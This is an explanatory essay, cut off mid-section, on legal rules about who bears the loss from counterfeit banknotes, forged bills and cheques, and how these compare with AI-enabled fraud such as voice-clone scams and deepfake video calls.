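# Who bears the loss from an undetected fake: the counterfeit-note rule and AI-enabled fraud

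## What happens to a counterfeit note and who is left with the loss

A counterfeit banknote has no value, and neither a commercial bank nor the central bank will exchange it for a real one. A shop that accepts a fake €50 note and later deposits it at the bank loses the note and gets nothing for it. Under this counterfeit rule, the loss falls on the last holder, meaning the person or business holding the note when someone detects the fake, even if they accepted it honestly.

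Criminals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate a relative's voice, an invoice or a company director on a video call, and people who believe the fake send real money. As with a counterfeit note, someone has to bear the loss, whether that is the person who was deceived or one of the companies that carried the message or the payment. The counterfeit rule settles who bears the loss for paper money, and understanding how it does so helps in judging how far the same answer suits other fakes.

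### A fake €50 note, from the till to the bank

Suppose a customer buys €12 worth of groceries with a fake €50 note. The cashier does not notice and hands over the groceries and €38 in change. The shop has lost €38 plus what it paid for the groceries, although it may take days for anyone to find out.

The till is the only place where the shop could have avoided this loss at almost no cost. The European Central Bank's advice page, *Anti-counterfeiting*, advises cashiers who are unsure about a note to refuse it, politely ask for another and assume that the customer is innocent. In *Counterfeit Money*, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, more bluntly advises businesses not to hand over goods before they have valid payment, because nobody replaces fake money.

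Once the customer has left, the shop cannot legally give the note to someone else as change, because passing on a note that you know or believe to be fake is a crime. *What happens when you pay with counterfeit money?*, by Altmann for the Association of German Banks, explains that in Germany, paying with a counterfeit note counts as intentional if you knew it might be fake and used it anyway. The shop can take the note to the police or a bank, but it gets its money back only if the note turns out to be genuine.

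Suppose the shop doesn't notice the fake and feeds it into its bank's deposit machine. The machine sorts what it receives into categories that the ECB defines in *Classification and treatment of euro banknotes by customer-operated machines*, an annex to its cash-handling rules. If the machine recognises the image and format of a €50 note, but an authentication feature is missing or clearly out of tolerance, the note is a suspect counterfeit. The machine must keep it, even if the shop cancels the deposit, and the bank does not credit it. The bank must hand the note and information about the account holder to the authorities within 20 working days.

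The machine also has a category for notes it cannot classify as genuine or counterfeit, most of which are genuine notes in poor condition. The bank may credit these immediately, but it must send them to the central bank for authentication and normally keeps the depositor's details for eight weeks. So a credit to the shop's account does not prove that all the notes were genuine.

Some fakes get as far as the central bank. The Bundesbank's *Das Bargeld* describes how its branches check returned cash and sort out the counterfeits. Businesses that deposit cash there directly must first sign a direct debit mandate. Under the terms in the Bundesbank's *Barer Zahlungsverkehr für Bargeldgeschäftspartner* (2025), the Bundesbank uses that mandate to collect any shortfall in a deposit, expressly including fakes. If our shop belongs to a chain that banks its takings this way, the Bundesbank debits the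 chain's account €50 for the fake.

The shop's bank may not return the note. Article 6 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1338/2001* (2001) requires banks, bureaux de change and cash transporters to check the euro notes they intend to put back into circulation. Traders and casinos have the same duty insofar as they supply notes to the public through cash machines. All of them must withdraw any note they have sufficient reason to believe is counterfeit and immediately hand it to the authorities. Member states must penalise breaches, and in Germany a bank that fails to seize or report a fake can be fined up to €100,000.

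The duty to check notes and the loss from a fake therefore fall on different parties. An ordinary shop that runs no cash machine has no duty under Article 6 to check the notes it takes, but it bears the loss if it accepts a fake. Its bank does have that duty, but loses money only if it misses the fake, credits the shop and cannot charge the amount back.

The official statements of the rule are short. "You will receive no compensation for accepting a fake banknote," is how the ECB puts it. Altmann states the principle behind it: everyone is individually responsible for making sure that they do not accept counterfeit money. Neither statement makes an exception for a holder who was careful, or for a fake that was too good to spot. (There are cases in which an issuer or a bank has had to pay for a forgery, but they rest on other grounds.)

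### A fake $100 note at a Federal Reserve Bank

In the United States, one more commercial party is usually involved. A restaurant takes a fake $100 note and deposits it, and this time the bank's checks miss it. The bank credits the restaurant with $100, mixes the note with other cash and sends its surplus by armoured carrier to a regional Federal Reserve Bank.

Federal Reserve staff count and verify every note a bank deposits. At the Cleveland Fed, a high-speed sorting machine first checks the notes for damage and for their embedded security features. If it rejects a note, an operator runs it through a slower machine and examines it by hand, checking features such as the security thread and the colour-shifting ink. If the note still looks suspect, the Cleveland Fed charges the bank for its value and sends the note to the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting.

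All the Reserve Banks work this way. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Handling Counterfeit Currency* explains that they do not accept deposits of counterfeit currency, so when one of them finds a fake, it deducts the difference from the commercial bank's reserve account. The bank is in much the same position as the German shop. It deposited something that was not money, and the Reserve Bank corrects the mistaken credit.

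If the bank's records still link the note to the restaurant's deposit, the bank has a basis for asking the restaurant for the $100 back. But if the note was mixed with cash from forty other customers, the bank will probably have to bear the loss. Banks avoid most losses from fakes because they usually detect the note while they can still identify the depositor, not because the rule gives them special protection.

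### The claim against the person who paid

The counterfeit rule governs what the last holder can get from a bank or an issuer. The customer who paid with the fake still owes the money, because handing over a counterfeit note does not legally count as payment.

An early American authority for this is the New York Supreme Court's 1807 decision in *Markle v. Hatfield*. Hatfield had sold goods to Markle and taken in payment a counterfeit note that looked like one from the Boston Branch Bank. A lower court found for Hatfield, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment.

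Some old English authorities supported the opposite rule. Under them, a creditor examines coin at his own risk, and accepting it settles the debt. In one case, a landlord put the rent in his purse, later found a counterfeit piece in it, and could not hold that against his tenant. The New York court thought these authorities weak because they relied on one another and on a case that the reports cited only at second hand. In any event, they concerned gold and silver coin. A bank note was then a bank's promise to pay, and the court saw no reason to presume that someone who accepts such a promise also accepts the risk that it is forged.

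The court took its rule from Roman law. If a creditor accepts brass believing it is gold, the debtor still owes gold, and the creditor can demand it if he offers to return the brass. French law had adopted the same doctrine, so the rule was not unique to New York. The court also declined to call Hatfield negligent for missing the fake, because he probably could not have told at the time whether the note was good. That point matters for any fake that its recipient (the person or business that accepts it as genuine and acts on it) cannot detect.

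A customer who unknowingly pays with a fake €50 note still owes the shop €50, and has the same kind of claim against whoever gave them the note. In principle the loss can pass back from holder to holder until it reaches the counterfeiter, but in practice it stops with the first person who cannot say or prove where the note came from.

For a shop that usually happens at once. It does not take cash customers' names, and by the time the bank rejects the note, dozens of them may have paid with a fifty. Finding the right customer, even if it were possible, would cost the shop more than €50. On the form for submitting suspect notes, Germany's Bundesbank asks for the previous holder, which in retail means the person who paid. If nobody can trace that person, the business that submits the note counts as the last known holder.

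The claim is worth something when the payer is known and the sum is large, as when a private buyer pays for a used car in cash. Even then, the seller cannot offer the fake back, a complication the judges of 1807 did not face. The bank has passed the note to the authorities, and the Bundesbank warns that returning counterfeit money is as illegal as making it. The seller would presumably have to rely on paperwork, and the buyer can reply that the fake came from somebody else.

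### When the customer says the fake came from the bank

A bank can give the same reply. Suppose you withdraw $500, go home, and find that one of the notes is fake. You know the payer, who is certainly solvent, so by the reasoning in *Markle v. Hatfield* you should have a good claim. But you would have trouble proving that the note came from the bank.

In *I discovered that I had received a counterfeit bill from the bank*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, responds to a customer whose bank has refused to reimburse them. The OCC calls this a "factual dispute", in which the customer can claim that the note came from the bank and the bank can claim that the customer got it elsewhere after leaving. It refers the customer to the Secret Service for counterfeiting investigations, but suggests no way of getting the money back.

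A withdrawal slip does not prove that a fake came from the bank, because it records the amount of cash you received and not the particular notes. Customers who check their notes at the counter are in a better position, since the bank can then hardly claim that the fake came from somewhere else. At a cash machine, there may be nobody to show the note to.

In the euro area, the bank can also point to its own procedures. Under the ECB's annex, cash machines that check notes may not dispense any they find suspect or cannot clearly authenticate. A given fake is therefore unlikely to have come from a machine, though it is possible, and a customer who does get one this way will find it harder to convince anyone because the checks are usually good. Since the customer is the one asking for money, the customer bears the loss if the dispute cannot be resolved.

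### AI-enabled fraud and the question of consent

AI-enabled fraud uses AI-generated or AI-altered voice, video, text, documents or images to deceive the victim. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, gives examples in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In "distress" scams, the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a family member in trouble. Other criminals write emails in the style of a company's chief executive to request a wire transfer, or promote fake investment clubs with fabricated videos of celebrities.

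Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* that attacks using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) often finish in under 90 minutes, whereas older wire fraud typically took two or three days of emails and trust-building. In some deepfake cases, the victim sends the money within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact.

Someone who accepts a counterfeit note gives up goods for a fake payment, whereas someone deceived by a cloned voice is persuaded to send real money. A bank transfer also involves a sending bank and a receiving bank, either of which might have stopped it.

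Because banks carry out the payment, the law distinguishes payments by whether the account holder consented to them, a question that never arises with cash. A payment made from an account without the holder's consent is unauthorised. For example, *Zur Haftung des Kunden einer gestohlenen EC-Karte* (2023), a judgment of the Munich local court (AG München), concerned cash that somebody withdrew from a customer's account about 15 minutes after the customer's card was stolen. In authorised payment fraud, which UK law calls authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the account holder into making the payment. A father who hears his daughter's cloned voice and transfers €5,000 has authorised the payment, although what he believed about it was false.

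Deception alone does not determine who bears the loss. Anwaltskanzlei Lenné's *LG Köln* (2024) summarises a case in which fraudsters made the bank's number appear on a customer's phone display and then took about €10,000 from the account. The customer had fallen for a fake, as the father did, but the payments were unauthorised, and the Cologne regional court ordered the bank to refund them. If the same caller had talked the customer into sending the money himself, the claim against the bank would have been different. AI can be used for either kind of fraud, since a cloned voice can persuade a customer to pay or convince a bank that it is talking to the customer.

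The victim of an authorised payment fraud has a claim against the fraudster, just as a shop has one against the person who passed it a fake note, and the claim often fails for the same reason. But transfers leave a trail. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. A shopkeeper with a fake note could not expect to recover that share. However, the team handled only a small part of the problem, and the $679 million equals about 3% of all the losses that victims reported to the FBI that year.

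### How large the losses are

Counterfeit notes are rare. Authorities withdrew some 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation. Just over half of the fakes were €50 notes. The ECB gives no total value, but its breakdown by denomination implies a face value of roughly €23 million.

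The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports a loss of €4 million in Germany from just under 68,000 counterfeit notes. Many were poor fakes, and people accepted some that had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them.

| 2025 | Cases | Loss | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake euro notes withdrawn (ECB) | 444,000 notes | about €23 million (face value) | about €51 |
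| Fake euro notes in German payments (Bundesbank) | 67,963 notes | €4 million | about €59 |
| AI-related complaints in the United States (FBI) | 22,364 complaints | $893 million | about $40,000 |

The average loss matters at least as much as the total. A shop can absorb the loss of a €50 note, and few people would go to court over one, but a loss of $40,000 can wipe out a household's savings. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, well over a third of the total.

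The $893 million is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2025. Most of it, $632 million, came from investment scams rather than the cloned voices that get so much attention. Businesses lost $30 million to AI-related email fraud in 135 complaints, an average of over $220,000 each. Victims of distress scams lost just over $5 million, which is still more than Germany's entire loss from fake notes, though the United States has about four times as many people.

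The FBI's figure could be too high or too low. IC3 adds the label "AI related" to a complaint to track the tool used, separately from the type of crime. The label depends on what victims report, so the figure might include some scams where AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as a fake AI trading platform. The FBI is more worried about undercounting. It notes that total losses to investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved.

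To correct for under-reporting, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times what victims reported, so it seems to have used the same multiplier for both. If so, the estimate accounts for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that the voice or video was fake.

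This problem is much smaller for fake notes. A counterfeit that reaches a bank normally ends up in the statistics even if its holder never noticed it, because a machine checks the note, whereas there is no comparable check on a phone call after the money has gone.

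## When someone other than the last holder pays for a forgery

The counterfeit rule leaves the loss with the last holder because a bank or the issuer recognises the fake and refuses it. Occasionally the party who is supposed to pay does so on a forgery and finds out later. American courts generally do not let that party take the money back from an honest recipient, a rule they took from an English case of 1762.

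### Two forged bills in Benjamin Sutton's name

A bill of exchange is a written order in which one person tells another to pay a sum of money to a third. Eighteenth-century merchants used bills to pay each other over long distances. The holder of a bill could sell it before it fell due, so the person who finally collected the money might never have met the person who wrote it.

*Contracting Around Finality* (Grengs and Adams, 2005) sets out the facts of *Price v. Neal*. Benjamin Sutton had deposited money with John Price in London. A forger called Lee wrote two bills in Sutton's name, each ordering Price to pay £40, and Edward Neal bought both bills honestly and for full value. When one bill fell due, Price sent his servant to pay it. Price had signed an acceptance, which is a promise to pay, on the other bill before Neal bought it, and he paid that one too. Price learned only much later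 that Sutton had signed neither. The authorities hanged Lee, and Price sued Neal for the £80.

Price argued that he had paid by mistake. The judge, Lord Mansfield, held that Price could recover the money only if it was against conscience for Neal to keep it, and found that it was not. Price, not Neal, had a duty to make sure the handwriting was Sutton's before paying. By paying one bill without hesitation, Price had also encouraged Neal to deal in the other. Even if Price had not been careless at all, Mansfield would not shift the loss from one innocent man to another.

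Mansfield's judgment gives at least two reasons. Price was the one who could check the signature, and a court should not move a loss between two equally innocent people. Later judges and scholars added others. Dow's *The Doctrine of Price v. Neal in English and American Forgery Law* lists eleven justifications, some of which conflict. One of the most popular is finality, the idea that at some point people must be able to treat a payment as settled.

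If Price has to pay because he could have recognised the signature, he should be excused when a forgery is too good for anyone to detect. The quality of the forgery is irrelevant if he has to pay because payments must be final.

### A bank that accepted altered versions of its own notes

In *Bank of the United States v. Bank of Georgia* (1825), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to banknotes. At the time, American banks issued their own notes, and they periodically paid in the notes they had collected from each other. In February 1819, the Bank of the United States paid a batch of the Bank of Georgia's notes into its account there, and the Bank of Georgia credited them as cash. Someone had removed the ink of the printed amounts on 78 of the notes and changed 38 fives to fifties and 40 tens to hundreds. The signatures were genuine. The altered notes had a total face value of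 $5,900.

The Bank of Georgia tried to return the notes after 19 days. The Bank of the United States refused to take them back and sued for the balance of its account.

Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the court's opinion, accepted that both banks were innocent. But the Bank of Georgia kept a register of every note it had issued, with its date, number, letter and amount. All its genuine $100 notes then in circulation bore the letter A, and 23 of the 40 altered hundreds bore a B, C or D. The depositor didn't know this, but a clerk who did could have caught those 23 by checking the letter.

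Story held that a bank is bound to know its own notes, because it profits from circulating them and can protect itself with secret marks that nobody else can check. A bank that receives a forged version without objecting adopts it as its own. Story thought the Bank of Georgia had probably been careless, but he did not rest the decision on that. He distinguished the ordinary case, in which someone pays with a forged note of another bank, and cited *Markle v. Hatfield* for the rule that the payer still owes the money.

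He also argued that delay harms the holder, who may no longer be able to find out where the notes came from. The court required no proof of actual harm, because a possible loss was enough. That makes the rule simple to apply, but here it protected a holder that knew where the notes came from and whom to ask for its money. The Bank of the United States had received them from a bank in Huntsville, Alabama, and had already written to ask for an exchange.

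Despite this decision, a Federal Reserve Bank can charge a fake $100 note back to the bank that deposited it. One explanation is that it catches the fake soon enough. In *Cooke v. United States* (1875), which Grengs and Adams quote, the Supreme Court gave an issuer the chance to examine paper presented to it, but required it to reject a forgery as soon as it ought to have discovered it. On that reasoning, a central bank that inspects a deposit promptly and debits the fakes has not adopted them. Central banks can also settle the point by contract, as the Bundesbank does with its direct debit mandate.

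A government that fails to catch a forgery before paying can bear the loss like anyone else. In *United States v. Chase National Bank* (1920), another U.S. Supreme Court case, Sergeant Howard, a finance clerk, forged a lieutenant's name on an official draft and cashed it at a bank in Vermont. The Treasury paid the draft, discovered the forgery two weeks later, and could not get its money back.

### Should it matter who got paid before the forgery came to light?

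On 1 July 1905, the Bank of Wyndmere in North Dakota presented a cheque for $60.25 to a bank in the town of Lisbon. The cheque appeared to come from two of the Lisbon bank's customers, ranchers who lived more than 20 miles away, and the bank paid it. The ranchers came in on 20 July, looked through their paid cheques and found one they had never signed. Under *Price v. Neal*, the Lisbon bank would have had to bear the loss. In *First National Bank v. Bank of Wyndmere*, Judge Engerud (1906), writing for the state's supreme court, rejected that rule and let the Lisbon bank's claim go ahead.

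Engerud reasoned that nobody gives cash or goods for a cheque without trusting either the cheque or the person who offers it. If the cheque turns out to be forged, the recipient has misjudged it and has already lost the money before presenting it for payment. If the Lisbon bank had noticed the false signature and refused to pay, Wyndmere would have borne the loss. Wyndmere could hope to escape the consequences of its mistake and keep the $60.25 only because of what Engerud called the "accidental circumstance" that the Lisbon bank also missed the forgery.

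Engerud would have let recipients keep the money only if the payment itself had misled them and left them worse off. A merchant who waits for a cheque to clear before releasing the goods could keep the money, but one who has already handed them over could not. This answers the complaint about luck quite well. Under this rule, the Neal of *Price v. Neal* could have kept the £40 for the bill he bought in reliance on Price's written acceptance. He already owned the other bill when Price paid it, so he would probably have had to return that money, unless he had lost a claim against an earlier holder because of the delay.

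Few American courts followed Engerud. Dow found that even those that rejected *Price v. Neal* still protected honest recipients who had relied on the payment, and that only Pennsylvania abolished the rule by statute. English courts moved much further from the rule. They decided in 1841 that even a careless payer could recover a mistaken payment, and little of the rule survives in England today.

Engerud also argued that the two American precedents courts usually cited were about banknotes, which circulate as money, and he saw no reason to treat private cheques the same way. *Check Fraud* (2023), a post on the legal blog Credit Slips, updates this point. A bank can build security marks into its own notes. A man like Price received bills from only a few people and could have agreed a private sign with them, such as two dots over an "i". But a large modern bank has millions of customers, other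 companies print their cheques, and the bank often sees only an image. If a criminal copies a genuine cheque and changes the name on it, the copy carries the customer's real signature.

The duty to know your own paper is convincing when you have a test that other people lack, as the Bank of Georgia did with its letter A. Without such a test, making the payer bear the loss needs another justification. The official comment on the American cheque rules more or less acknowledged this when it called finality a "less fictional" reason than the payer's supposed ability to recognise a signature. The rules still left the loss with the payer.

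A bank that has to pay for forgeries also has a reason to get better at catching them, even if it uses software and never compares a signature. Grengs and Adams cite American Bankers Association figures showing that attempted cheque fraud against US banks rose from $2.2 billion in 1999 to $4.3 billion in 2001, while the banks' losses rose only from $679 million to $698 million. This is weak evidence that liability encourages detection, because the figures cover many kinds of cheque fraud and nobody knows how the banks would have behaved under a different rule.

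### Portugal, 1925: fakes from the official printer

No shopkeeper could have detected the fakes in the Portuguese banknote affair, because the same company printed both them and the genuine notes. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan) describes how Artur Alves Reis, a 28-year-old white-collar worker, convinced the London printer Waterlow and Sons that he represented the Bank of Portugal.

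His associate Marang made the approach. According to Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, Marang went to London in December 1924 with a letter of introduction and met the company's chairman, Sir William Waterlow. He told Waterlow that a Dutch syndicate was going to invest in Angola, then a Portuguese colony, and needed notes identical to those used in Portugal, which it would overprint with "ANGOLA" after delivery. He stressed that the contract was highly confidential. Such secrecy discourages a separate-channel check, which means confirming a request by another route, such as asking the Bank of Portugal through a contact Waterlow already had.

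Waterlow printed 580,000 notes of 500 escudos each from the official plates. The conspirators set up a bank to circulate them. The British Historical Society of Portugal's *The Portuguese Banknote Scandal* puts the illicit notes at about 16.5% of all banknotes in circulation in the country.

A Lisbon newspaper exposed the scheme on 5 December 1925. Two days later the Bank of Portugal announced that it would withdraw every 500-escudo note of that design and exchange it for other money. It exchanged genuine and fake notes alike until 26 December, taking in 207,706 fakes. Under the ordinary counterfeit rule, each holder of a fake would have lost 500 escudos, or a little over £5. But the public could not tell the notes apart, and the Bank feared a monetary crisis if people stopped trusting the currency.

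The Bank then sued Waterlow for breach of contract. In *Banco de Portugal v. Waterlow* (1932), the printer admitted that it had broken an implied promise not to print the Bank's notes without authority. It had believed Marang, but that was no defence. The parties argued about how much money the Bank had lost.

CaseMine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal* summarises the two positions. The Bank claimed the face value of every good note it had given out for a fake. Waterlow replied that the Bank had lost only the cost of paper and printing, because Portuguese notes were not convertible into gold and the Bank could print more whenever it liked. Waterlow also argued that the Bank had learned to distinguish the fakes by 9, 10 or 16 December and should have stopped exchanging them then.

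The courts disagreed widely about the amount:

- Mr Justice Wright, who tried the case, initially awarded the Bank £531,851 in December 1930, according to Papers Past's *False Bank Notes*, a newspaper report. Another report in the same archive, Papers Past, shows that he had taken off £80,000 because the Bank had not done enough to limit its loss. After a further hearing on the amount, he apparently raised the award, since CaseMine gives his judgment as £569,421.
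- The Court of Appeal reduced the award to £300,000, with one of its three judges dissenting.
- The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, raised it to £610,392 by three votes to two. The majority started from a total loss of £1,098,822, which included £6,541 for printing, and subtracted £488,430 that the Bank had recovered from the conspirators' assets.

The two dissenting Lords would have awarded only £8,922 for printing. The majority reasoned that a central bank that issues a note gives up purchasing power and takes on a liability for the full amount, even if it will only ever honour the note with another note. The majority also found it reasonable to continue the exchange until 26 December, because stopping earlier would have destroyed public confidence.

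The minority was right that replacement notes cost the Bank very little to make. But the conspirators had used the fakes to acquire real assets, so someone had to bear the loss. If the Bank had printed more notes and done nothing else, the loss could have spread to everyone who held escudos, through higher prices. The question of who bears the loss also arises when a bank refunds a fraud victim, because the bank may recover the money from its other customers.

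Waterlow controlled the plates and had promised to print only for the Bank. The decision did not rest on a finding that it could easily have detected Marang's deception. Ordinary holders had made no such promise and could not have protected themselves by checking their notes.

### India's short-lived transfer of the loss to banks

India tried making banks bear the loss from ordinary counterfeits. Under a policy that the Reserve Bank of India announced for 2012–13 and put into effect in June 2013, counter staff checked that a deposit added up and contained no damaged notes, then credited it in full. Banks looked for counterfeits only later, in the back office or at the vault, and bore the loss from any they found because the customer had already been credited.

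The Reserve Bank paid banks 25% of the face value of each fake note of 100 rupees or more that they reported. A bank that reported a fake 1,000-rupee note therefore lost 750 rupees.

Such a scheme makes sense because someone who expects to lose the value of a suspicious note has a motive to spend it quietly, whereas a customer who gets full credit can safely bring it to the bank. The bank is also better equipped than most of its customers to find fakes. Partial compensation rewards it for reporting them, and bearing the remaining 75% of the loss gives it a reason to keep them out. The risk is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. A shop that is sure of full credit has little reason to examine the notes it accepts, and a criminal could even deposit fakes directly.

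The Reserve Bank reversed the policy in August 2015 and told banks to check notes by machine when customers hand them in. Banks may not credit a counterfeit, whether they find it at the counter or later in the back office. The last holder again bears the loss, as in the euro area.

### Who bears a forged cheque in the United States

American cheque law uses both approaches, assigning the loss to different parties depending on the type of forgery. Most of this law is in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the US states have adopted with some variations.

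Suppose a thief steals a blank cheque from you, forges your signature and deposits it at another bank. You never ordered the payment, so your bank generally may not take the money from your account and has to put it back if it already has. Under the rule in *Price v. Neal*, contained in section 3-418 of the Code, your bank usually cannot recover the money from the other bank if that bank took the cheque honestly and gave value for it.

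If the thief instead steals a cheque you signed and changes the payee's name, the loss normally falls on the bank that accepted the deposit. A bank that presents a cheque for payment guarantees that nobody has altered it. The depositor is also a customer of the bank that accepted the cheque, and that bank is in a better position to identify them.

| What the criminal does | Who usually bears the loss | Reason |
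|---|---|---|
| Forges the account holder's signature | The bank that pays the cheque | It is supposed to know its customer's signature |
| Changes the payee on a genuine cheque | The bank of deposit | It guaranteed that the cheque was unaltered |
| Copies a genuine cheque and changes the payee on the copy | The bank that pays the cheque | The account holder never authorised the copy |
| Pays a seller with a fake cashier's cheque | The seller who deposits it | The bank named on it refuses to pay |

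Credit Slips points out that one criminal can alter both a cheque and a copy of it, then deposit both. The paying bank bears the loss on the copy and the bank of deposit bears the loss on the original, although the fraud is much the same. If the paying bank receives only images, it may not be able to tell which is which.

The post proposes making the bank of deposit liable for forged signatures too. That bank cannot recognise the signature of another bank's customer, but it can investigate people before opening accounts for them and close the account of a customer whose cheques keep turning out to be fraudulent. The proposal would thus make a party liable if it can stop the criminal, even if it cannot spot the fake.

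Some American payment rules already take this approach. If a company collects money from your account by electronic direct debit, the company's bank guarantees that you authorised it. A 2002 amendment to the Code added a similar guarantee for certain cheques that a seller creates remotely, for example after a telephone sale. These cheques typically have no handwritten signature for the paying bank to check.

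### How carelessness divides the loss

Unlike the counterfeit rule, cheque law takes account of how careful people were. Two sections of the Code can move all or part of a loss from the bank back to its customer.

Section 3-406 covers carelessness before the forgery. If your failure to take ordinary care contributes substantially to a forged signature, you cannot rely on the forgery against a bank that paid the cheque in good faith. If the bank was also careless, you share the loss according to how much each of you contributed to it. Each side has to prove that the other was careless. Suppose a company leaves its blank cheques and signature stamp in an unlocked drawer, and an employee uses them to steal $10,000. If a court finds the company 60% responsible and the bank 40%, the company bears $6,000 and the bank $4,000.

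Section 4-406 covers the customer's carelessness after a forgery. A customer who receives bank statements must examine them reasonably promptly and report any payment they should have recognised as unauthorised. Once a customer has had a reasonable time, up to 30 days, to report a first forgery and has not done so, the customer generally bears any later forgeries by the same thief that the bank pays in good faith before hearing about the problem. Here too the loss is divided if the bank's lack of ordinary care contributed to it. A customer who has not reported a forged signature within one year loses the claim altogether, however careless the bank was.

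Grengs and Adams report that most banks compare signatures only on unusually large cheques. Under the Code, a bank that does this still exercises ordinary care if it processes cheques automatically, follows its own procedures and does not depart unreasonably from what banks generally do. A bank may therefore bear a loss because it is supposed to know a signature, even though it was not careless in failing to look at it.

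Dividing the loss in this way seems fairer than leaving all of it with one party, but it requires someone to establish the facts. Grengs and Adams argue that a bank can claim that its customer was careless and refuse to pay. The customer must then decide whether to sue, even though suing over a small cheque would cost more than it could recover. They conclude that innocent people almost certainly bear losses that the Code assigns to banks. They have no figures for how often this happens, but banks have a clear incentive to refuse. The counterfeit rule at least avoids this expense, since nobody has to investigate how carefully a shop examined a €50 note.

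### Why the depositor pays for a fake cashier's cheque

A cashier's cheque is a cheque that a bank draws on itself. Sellers like it because the bank owes the money, so they don't have to worry that the buyer's account is empty. But they don't have this protection if the bank never issued the cheque.

Suppose you sell a car for $8,000 and deposit the buyer's cashier's cheque. Your bank lets you withdraw the money the next business day, as US rules often require, and you hand over the car. A few days later, the bank named on the cheque returns it as a counterfeit. Your bank takes the $8,000 back out of your account, and if you have already spent the money, you owe the bank whatever your balance doesn't cover.

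Your bank can do this because the credit was provisional. Section 4-214 of the Code generally lets a bank reverse a credit if the cheque comes back unpaid. By depositing the cheque, you also guaranteed to your bank that the signatures were authentic, even though you couldn't have known. You still have a claim against the buyer, if you can find them.

*Price v. Neal* does not help you, because it protects people only after someone has paid their forged paper. A bank can check a cashier's cheque against its own records, as the Bank of Georgia could have checked its register, and normally rejects a fake before payment becomes final. If the bank had paid yours by mistake and missed the deadline for returning it, you could probably have kept the $8,000. That does not happen often, because the deadline is usually midnight on the banking day after the cheque arrives.

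The seller wrongly treats money that is available for withdrawal as proof that the cheque is good. It is safer to call the issuing bank before handing over the car, since the bank can check whether it issued the cheque. The call takes a few minutes, and the number should come from an independent source because a forger can print a false one on the cheque.

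## Why leaving the loss with the recipient can work, and when it stops working

A car seller who calls the issuing bank spends a few minutes to protect $8,000, but nobody would spend that long checking a €50 note. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are, how well the check works and how much money is at stake. The counterfeit rule relies on recipients making roughly this calculation. They bear the loss, so they have a reason to check as long as checking helps.

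### The recipient's calculation

Quercioli and Smith (2015) model this mathematically in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*. Counterfeiters decide how good to make their fakes, and everyone else decides how closely to examine notes before accepting them. Recipients also compete with one another in what Quercioli and Smith call a "hot potato" game, because a fake that one person misses passes to the next.

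A recipient loses money only if three things happen: the note is fake, the recipient misses it, and the next party catches it. If the next party misses it too, the recipient has unknowingly passed it on and loses nothing. (The model assumes that nobody knowingly passes on a fake.) The recipient therefore tries to minimise

e + k(1 − v)dD

where

- e is verification effort, meaning the time, money and attention a recipient spends checking whether something is genuine
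- k is the share of notes that are fake
- v is the recipient's chance of spotting a fake, which rises with effort and falls with the quality of the fake
- d is the chance that the next party catches it
- D is the value of the note.

Suppose one note in 10,000 is fake, which is about the rate Quercioli and Smith give for US dollars, and the recipient and the next party each have a 50% chance of spotting a fake. The recipient's expected loss on a $100 bill is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 = $0.0025, or a quarter of a cent.

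Even a perfect check would save this recipient only a quarter of a cent per note. If a cashier costs the shop $15 an hour, that pays for 0.6 seconds of the cashier's time. Feeling the paper while taking the note is worth the time, but holding every note up to the light is not.

The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, recommends checking two or three security features, which would usually take longer than that. It can have good reasons to recommend more checking than would pay off for any one shop, because a shop that catches a fake keeps it from reaching another customer, and counterfeiting becomes less profitable if most shops check.

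But part of what a shop gains by refusing a fake is someone else's loss. If the customer is innocent, the refusal leaves them with the worthless note. Quercioli and Smith (2006), in *Counterfeit $$$*, noted that people who check their money hurt each other in this way. So a recipient's private incentive to check can be stronger or weaker than would be best for everyone.

### Why effort rises with the stake

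People have more to lose from a fake $100 note than from a fake $5 note, so they check it more closely. In the model, competition among counterfeiters reinforces this. If people checked both notes equally, a fake hundred would bring in twenty times as much as a fake five of the same quality. Counterfeiters would switch to hundreds, the share of fake hundreds would rise, and recipients would check hundreds more closely until the extra profit was gone.

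The fakes that reach the Federal Reserve Banks are evidence for this. The Reserve Banks' share of all the counterfeits found in circulation falls as the denomination rises from $1 to $50, even though fake small notes are generally the worst made and shops and banks should catch most of them early. Quercioli and Smith attribute this to hardly anyone looking at small notes. The $100 note is an exception, perhaps because commercial banks miss the best fakes.

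Counterfeiters also put more work into valuable notes. Quercioli and Smith cite earlier research that classed nearly three-quarters of the fake hundreds found in circulation as high quality, compared with about a fifth of the fifties and under 3% of smaller notes. This largely offsets people's extra care. The stake is twenty times larger with a $100 note than with a $5 note, but the share of fakes that got into circulation fell by less than half. Presumably a criminal who prepares a deepfake video call to steal $1 million also makes a better fake because the stake is large, which would offset some of the victim's extra checking.

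### When fakes become cheaper to make

If counterfeiting becomes cheaper, more people do it. With more fakes in circulation, recipients check more carefully. Counterfeiters respond by improving their fakes, because quality now costs less and is worth more against careful recipients.

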